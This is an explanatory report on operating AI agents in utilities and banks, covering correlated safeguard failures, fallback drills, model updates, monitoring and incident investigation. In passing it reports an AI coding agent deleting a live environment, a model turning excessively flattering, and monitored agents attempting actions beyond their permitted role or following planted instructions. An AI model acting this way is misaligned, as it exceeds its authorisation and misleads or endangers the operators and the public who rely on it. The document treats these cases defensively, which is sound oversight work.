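Operators often combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends heavily on whether they fail for separate reasons. If each of two layers fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The beta-factor model allows for shared causes. If p is each layer's failure rate and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both layers, then:

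chance that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If 10% of failures share a cause, the result is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

That is about eleven times worse than with independent layers. If 1,000 dangerous plans a year reached these two layers, about one a year would get past both, instead of one every ten years.

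| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00010 | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 2 times |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 11 times |
| 20% | 0.00206 | 21 times |

Adding a third layer that is vulnerable to the same cause hardly helps. With β at 10%, a third layer reduces the chance of total failure only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. Halving β to 5% with only two layers reduces it to 0.00059. An operator with two decent safeguards should therefore usually spend money on separating them before buying a third.

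*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical beta factors of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher ones when the parts share their design, environment or maintenance. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggested higher values, from 11% to 20% depending on the kind of equipment, after a review of about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. These figures come from valves, sensors and similar devices, so an operator can't simply apply them to AI, but they show that engineers can overestimate independence even for equipment they know well.

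### What supposedly separate layers can share

Four shared causes matter most for AI:

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both layers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The same data | The agent and the load check both use an outage list that omits a line under repair | Give the check its own readings from the line |
| The same model | One copy drafts a plan and another approves the same mistake | Check the plan with conventional software |
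| The same cloud | The agent and its backup go offline together | Run the backup on the operator's own computers |
| The same vendor | One faulty update changes both the agent and its limits | Buy them from different companies, or update them on different days |

When a safety check relies on the same data as the agent, the problem is easy to miss because the check itself may be sound. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports a simulation of a local power network in which an ordinary safety check using the agent's own data approved 95% of unsafe requests when that data was false, while a check with independent meter readings approved 3.1%.

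The tools for repairing a service can also depend on that service. Rogers' engineers normally reached their routers through a management network that relied on the core network. When the core failed, remote staff couldn't reach the routers, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Many employees used Rogers' own mobile service and couldn't phone each other, so the company sent out SIM cards from competitors. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners attribute the delay partly to the number of changes Rogers had made that night, which left staff unsure which one to reverse.

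An operator can look for these dependencies by asking which safeguards would still work without the outage list, then without the internet connection, and so on. It should also ask which would still work if the information they rely on were wrong, because a missing outage list sets off an alarm but a wrong one may not.

### A second model as a safeguard

The evidence suggests that using another company's model to check the first provides some independence, but much less than people might expect from models made by different companies.

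Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. An operator that buys the two best models could therefore get less independence than it expects.

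The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It is not a beta factor, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. But agreement on a wrong answer is the most dangerous case for an operator that treats disagreement as its warning.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models produced their text, then formed groups of five that voted on test questions. Groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The tests did not include agents that use tools.

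Voting can also add failures. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three fairly small models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. The majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes made by individual models. The remaining mistake got through because one model was unavailable and the other two disagreed. The best single model made no mistakes, so the vote protected against the weaker models but did not clearly improve on the best one. Nine chemicals are too few to settle how often such models fail together, but the test shows that an operator needs to plan for a model being unavailable.

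A second model from another provider protects better against outages than against errors. It can keep working when the first provider's servers fail, but it may have the same blind spots. A power-flow calculation is better than another language model for catching a wrong switching plan, provided it doesn't use the same faulty data.

### Planning for a day without the AI

A fallback plan starts with how long the service can run without the AI. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that every process using AI in operational technology be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. They also tell operators to set thresholds for switching back, because an AI that is giving bad answers won't shut down on its own. The shift supervisor should be authorized to turn the AI off without first calling the vendor.

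In a hypothetical bank payment centre, rules hold 600 payments an hour for review. Twelve reviewers use an AI agent that collects the customer's history and recommends a decision. Each review takes one minute with the agent and six minutes without it, so the team can review 720 payments an hour with the agent but only 120 without it.

New payments stop arriving at 17:00, and the bank must decide on all of them by 18:00. At 13:00, with no backlog, the agent goes offline. Another 2,400 payments will arrive that afternoon. If the agent is offline for T hours, the team can finish on time only if:

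120 × T + 720 × (5 − T) ≥ 2,400

T ≤ 2

The longest tolerable outage is therefore two hours. It would be only an hour and a half if the agent failed at 15:30, because the team would have less time to catch up. Adding twelve reviewers during the 13:00 outage would extend the limit only to two and a half hours, because each person does much less without the agent.

For a longer outage, the bank has to decide which payments come first. If one in ten is urgent, such as wages or the money for a house purchase, that makes 240 urgent payments during the afternoon. The bank needs a simple way to find them without the AI, perhaps by payment type and amount. The others can wait until the next day.

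The plan then depends on how well the reviewers still do the job by hand:

| Reviewers during the outage | Payments reviewed per hour | Latest time to start on urgent payments |
|---|---|---|
| 12, in practice (6 minutes each) | 120 | 16:00 |
| 12, out of practice (12 minutes each) | 60 | 14:00 |
| 8, out of practice, because 4 never learned | 40 | Too late even at 13:00; 40 urgent payments miss the deadline |

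On paper, the bank has the same fallback in all three cases. If the team is practised, the supervisor can wait up to three hours to see whether the agent returns, but only one hour if the team is out of practice.

A second provider could keep the faster process going during an outage, but only if the bank has already tried its model. The second model should run on a different cloud from the first, and the bank could send it a small share of real cases every day to keep the connection working and reveal any change in its answers. The bank should also ask how much capacity the provider guarantees, because when a large AI service fails, many of its customers may turn to the same alternative at once.

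Each reviewer could practise working without the agent for an hour a week. If two reviewers do this at a time, the team still handles 620 payments an hour, which is enough to avoid a backlog. This practice maintains individual skills, but it doesn't show whether the whole centre can cope without the agent.

For that, the bank has to run a drill with the AI switched off for everyone. A one-hour drill would leave 480 payments waiting, and the team would need about four hours to clear them once the agent was back. The bank should therefore hold the drill early on a quiet day. It should record how many payments the team reviewed, whether staff found the urgent ones and whether the older systems still worked. Other drills should run the agent in a copy of the system and feed it wrong information, to see how long staff take to notice and turn it off.

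### Will the fallback still work in three years?

A fallback that works at launch may decay as people get used to the AI. Without the agent, the bank would need 60 reviewers to keep up with 600 payments an hour. It employs 12, and it won't hire another 48 just to cover outages. After a few good years, a manager may reasonably question whether even those 12 should spend time practising a slower method.

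Earlier successes can also weaken safeguards. Rogers originally rated its seven-phase network upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" because the earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore didn't need senior approval or a laboratory test for the change in the sixth phase that brought down the network. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms and recommends that operators practise for outages.

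These objections show that a written plan to "return to manual operation" is often unrealistic, but fallbacks can still be useful. The bank can protect wage payments and house purchases with fewer than 60 reviewers. It can also keep its older fraud rules running in the background, which costs little, and the rules don't lose skill without practice as staff do. The operator has to decide which reduced service to preserve, then pay for the people and systems that service needs.

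Drills can reveal the decay if they have a pass mark. The bank might require its team to review 120 payments an hour by hand, twice the rate at which urgent ones arrive. Someone outside the department should choose the date and count the results, because a manager who wants to pass could pick a quiet morning. If the team fails, the bank could give it more practice or handle a larger share of cases without the agent until the team passes.

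Some operators will decide that even this costs too much. The essential service then can't run without the AI, so the operator has to hold the AI to the same recovery target as its other critical systems. If the provider can't meet that target, the operator should reduce the AI's role.

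## Running the system: updates, monitoring and investigation

An operator designs its tests, limits and fallback for one version of a model, and the provider may withdraw that version within a year or two. Control equipment lasts much longer. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in a May 2026 opinion piece for Utility Dive that many utilities still run supervisory control systems "designed decades ago".

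### Models that retire before the equipment does

In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several developers, promised at least a year of availability and six months' notice. The notice an operator gets can therefore depend on which company it rents the model from. Providers revise these terms, so an operator should check the current ones before buying.

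Anthropic released a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2024, announced its retirement in August 2025 and withdrew it that October. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5, which it labelled a preview, through its developer interface for less than five months. If each model were available for a year, a control system with a 20-year life would outlast about 20 models.

Replacing an old model can be safer than keeping it for as long as possible. Claude Mythos 5's successor, for example, attacked outsiders far less often in UK AISI's simulations, although it also suspected more often that it was being tested. But staff know how the old model behaves, and the operator's evidence about it doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

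### A procedure for updates

For an agent that drafts switching plans, a cautious update has five steps:

1. Fix the version in use, so that nothing changes without a decision.
2. Run the acceptance tests again on the new version, adding every failure seen since the last update.
3. Run the new version alongside the old one, without letting anyone act on its output.
4. Release it in stages, starting with the work where a mistake would do least harm.
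5. Keep a way back until the new version has handled enough real work.

Providers usually offer dated versions of a model as well as a general name that always points to the newest version. The utility should insist on a dated version. The agent's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, its tools, the documents it reads and the provider's filters, so the utility should give the whole combination one release number and treat a change to any part as an update.

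Even a dated model version can start to behave differently. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the models. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its tests had not picked up the decline users were reporting. Customers who had fixed the version could not have detected the problem from the version number.

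Acceptance tests can also miss changes in behaviour that they weren't designed to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began reversing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A utility should give its dispatchers a few days with the new version in a simulator and take vague complaints seriously, because a dispatcher may notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it.

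Running the old and new versions side by side reduces the checking to a manageable amount. At 700 requests a day, two weeks produce 9,800 pairs of answers. If the versions disagree on 2% of them, engineers have 196 cases to examine, or about 33 hours of work at ten minutes each. They might find that the new version was right in 120 cases, the old one was right in 60, and neither was better in the other 16. The new version would be better on average, but it would have made 60 mistakes that the old one avoided. The engineers need to read those 60 before deciding whether to switch, since one might involve a live line. They should also check a sample of the cases where the versions agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

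A staged release has to last long enough to reveal a rare fault. If the new version drafts a dangerous plan once in 500 requests, the utility needs about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. If the new version handles 5% of the work, or 35 requests a day, that takes 43 days. Adding five days of acceptance tests and two weeks of parallel running brings the total to 62 days, longer than a 60-day notice period.

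Giving the new version 20% of the work cuts the last stage to 11 days and the total to 30, but dangerous plans then arrive four times as fast, so staff have less time to notice one before the next arrives. A small utility with 20 requests a day could not finish that quickly, because it would need 75 days to reach 1,500 requests even if the new version did all the work. It would have to rely on results the integrator had pooled from several customers.

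Security fixes often can't wait a month. If attackers are already using a flaw in the software around the model, the utility should install the fix, run a short set of safety-critical tests the same day and limit the agent to giving advice until the full tests are finished. It should not change the model at the same time, because if the agent then starts making mistakes, nobody will know which change to reverse.

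### When the old version is gone

Step five fails if the provider has switched off the model the operator needs to return to. The fallback has to be something that will still be available, such as a second provider's model that has passed the same tests, conventional software or the manual procedure.

The operator should therefore start moving to the new version as soon as it receives a retirement notice. It can ask for an extension, but should plan to finish by the original retirement date. If the new version hasn't passed its tests by then, the agent's work goes to the fallback. Managers will be tempted to lower the pass mark instead, especially if they have already cut the staff who did the work by hand, so the decision should be made by someone whose targets don't depend on the agent.

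Before the old version becomes unavailable, the utility should run its whole test set through it and save the answers so that engineers can still compare later versions with it. Running an open-weight model on the utility's own computers avoids forced retirement, but the utility then has to maintain the software that runs it, and the model will lack information about new equipment unless someone supplies it.

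### What to watch

Once the agent is in service, five measures cover most of what can go wrong without an alarm:

| Measure | What a change may mean | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, where staff reject or alter the output | The agent has got worse | A fall may mean that staff have stopped checking |
| Refusals | The provider has changed a filter | Evasive or partial answers don't look like refusals |
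| Delay | The provider's servers are overloaded | The average hides the slowest answers |
| Unusual actions | The agent is looking for a way around a limit, or someone has planted instructions | Software that blocks the action may not report the attempt |
| Drift, a gradual change in accuracy | The model, the network or the workload has changed | Each single error looks routine |

Staff need to know how much variation is normal. If they usually reject 30 of 1,000 plans a week, chance alone will put the count between about 19 and 41 in most weeks. The utility should investigate a count of 50 or a count of eight. The lower count could mean that the agent has improved, but an engineer should review a sample of approved plans before the utility concludes that. The utility should also split these figures by region and type of job, because national totals hid the failure of emergency calls at Optus.

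Blocked actions deserve the closest attention. Suppose an agent that may only draft plans tries to send one to the switching system, and its account permissions block the attempt. The service is unaffected, but the attempt is direct evidence of how the agent behaves, which the operator would otherwise have to infer from tests.

Drift is fairly easy to spot in a forecast because the true figure arrives the next day. For an agent that recommends or drafts, the operator has to create something to compare the output against. Drift in a forecast can still be expensive. The chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility, told reporters that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can swing demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour, according to Utility Dive.

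Engineers can give the agent the same 200 test cases every night to help them decide where to look first when errors rise. If its answers to these cases get worse, something about the agent has changed, perhaps at the provider's end. If they stay the same while errors on live work rise, the cause is more likely to be outside the agent, such as new equipment, different weather or a change in how staff write their notes. The test can miss a change that affects only cases unlike the 200.

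### What to record

Monitoring can show that something has changed, but finding out why a particular plan went wrong requires a record of that plan. The expert Wilden quoted in October 2026 thought most utilities could not produce one. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result, but it is plausible. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that can give different answers to the same question. Ordinary software logs record few of these.

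| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Release number, model version and settings | Which system produced the plan |
| The full text the agent received, with copies of every document | What it knew, and whether someone had planted instructions |
| Each tool it used, with the result | Whether it ran the checks it reported |
| The output, and the screen the dispatcher saw | What the dispatcher could have noticed |
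| The dispatcher's decision and the time it took | Whether the review was realistic |
| What the switches and relays then did | Whether the plan caused the outage |

Investigators need a copy of each document the agent read, because a linked document can change. The outage list that the agent read at 09:10 may have been corrected by 09:30, and an investigator who opens the link a week later will see the correct list and wonder how the agent missed the entry. The clocks on all these systems also have to agree so that investigators can put the events in order.

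Storage is a small part of the cost. At two megabytes each, 700 requests a day add up to about 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Protecting the records is harder, because a complete set of switching plans would be very useful to a saboteur. The operator should restrict who can read them and prevent the agent from editing or deleting them. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records may be too short, since planners can use a flawed study a year before anyone builds on it.

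The agent needs its own account. If it deletes a file while using an engineer's login, the log may show only that the engineer deleted it. Netwrix surveyed 2,317 security professionals and found that three-quarters of organisations weren't fully overseeing what their AI accounts did, and 76% couldn't immediately cut off an inactive account's access to data. Utility Dive reported the survey in June 2026. Netwrix sells products that address this problem, and the survey covered 60 industries, so the figures may not match those for utilities.

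A full record shows what the model received and produced, but it can't fully explain the output, which depends partly on how the provider trained the model. An operator can learn a lot more by running the same request many times. A mistake that appears in 95 of 100 repeats points to something stable in the model or its inputs, while one that appears in two suggests a rare fault that ordinary testing would easily miss.

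### New York's inventory

Regulators have begun to ask how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission said the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear".

According to Utility Dive, the commission's order requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its uses of AI and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will judge these against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the inventory would include old programs that forecast demand as well as new language-model agents. The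 commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", where a system works well until conditions change slightly.

New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, or around 16 November if that period began with the vote. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

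The inquiry is a good start because a regulator can't examine systems it doesn't know about. But an inventory every six months is a poor way to track products whose models can change between reports, and knowing that a system is "generative" doesn't show whether six utilities depend on the same model. The commission could fix both problems by asking for the provider, the version and the date of the last change. If it also asked how many outputs staff had rejected for safety reasons, it would have most of the quarterly near-miss report that infrastructure regulators lack.

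### Amazon's 13-hour outage

After a failure, companies and their critics often agree on the events but disagree on what to call the cause. In December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, based on accounts from Amazon employees, that an engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. They also described a second incident involving AI. In both cases, the engineers had made changes without the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

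Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, the company called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

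The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. The access settings explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the agent tried to do. Its critics can fairly ask whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted a live environment to solve the same problem. If most engineers wouldn't have, the AI made the outage more likely, and its involvement wasn't a "coincidence".

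Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking such a claim requires a count of all changes and not only of those that went wrong. If AI tools made 10% of a company's changes but 20% of its harmful ones, a change made with AI would be 2.25 times as likely to do harm as one made without it:

(20 ÷ 10) ÷ (80 ÷ 90) = 2.25

A company that doesn't record which changes involved AI can't do this calculation, so it can't rule out a problem either.

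Amazon's remedy was sensible in any case. It required a colleague's review for access to live systems, and it says it has a standing process for reviewing incidents, whether or not customers noticed them. Whether the outage is labelled an AI incident also affects the statistics. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the outage with both the press reports and Amazon's denial. Anyone counting AI incidents has to decide whether to include it, and a utility's regulator would face the same question if the utility blamed an incident on a password setting.

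### The outages of November 2026

People can also suspect that AI caused an outage before there is evidence for it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI.

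The flight grounding looked suspicious because the FAA had announced the nationwide expansion of SMART, its new air traffic planning system, only days before. *AI Is the Punching Bag. Accountability Is the Point* (Smith, 2026) points out that timing alone doesn't establish a cause. The FAA preliminarily attributed the grounding to excessive network traffic that had destabilised telecoms equipment, and listed work on a router among the circumstances. An investigator could test the suspicion by checking whether SMART had sent any traffic through the failed equipment, since the date of the announcement would be irrelevant if it hadn't.

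AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. Organisations have been hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The AI had apparently found real flaws, but an update failed. Operators already know how to deal with failed updates, though the pressure to act quickly was new. An operator that classifies the event as an AI failure may tighten the rules for its AI agents and leave its patching procedure unchanged.

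### Questions for an investigator

An investigation should work through the model, its configuration, its data and the operator before settling on a cause:

| Area | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Model | Which version produced the output? Does it repeat the mistake? Would the previous version have made it? |
| Configuration | What instructions, tools and permissions did it have? What changed in the days before? Which safeguard should have stopped it? |
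| Data | What did the agent read? Was it true at the time? Had anyone planted instructions in it? |
| Operator | What did the reviewer see, and for how long? Had staff reported similar mistakes? Did the fallback work? |

The organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence, as Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* Their examples come from hiring, lending and customer complaints, but a utility that rents its AI agent is in the same position. On the day of the outage, the utility should ask the integrator and the provider to preserve their records before routine deletion removes them.

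The most informative method is to replay the event and change one thing at a time. Take the agent that misread a local abbreviation after an unannounced change of model and treated a line under repair as available. With good records, engineers could run the request 100 times under each of four conditions. The results here are invented:

| Replay | Dangerous plans drafted | Dangerous plans shown to the dispatcher |
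|---|---|---|
| Exactly as on the day | 90 | 90 |
| With the previous model | 3 | 3 |
| With the abbreviation spelled out | 2 | 2 |
| With a load check that uses its own readings from the lines | 90 | 0 |

The change of model, the abbreviation and the missing check were all causes, because correcting any one of them would have prevented nearly every dangerous plan. The utility could truthfully blame the new model, and the integrator the utility's private shorthand. The missing check, in the last row, matters most for preventing the next outage, because an independent load check would also catch overloads that have nothing to do with abbreviations.

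To assign responsibility, the investigator also has to establish what each company knew, had promised and could reasonably have checked, which a replay cannot show. The integrator did not disclose the new model, but the utility knew that its abbreviations were unusual and may never have tested the system on them.

The second replay also requires the previous model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as the company exists, it will preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released. That makes a replay possible in principle, but the promise doesn't entitle customers to one. A utility that wants to answer the question should ask for that right in its contract, or at least save the old model's answers to its test cases before the retirement date.
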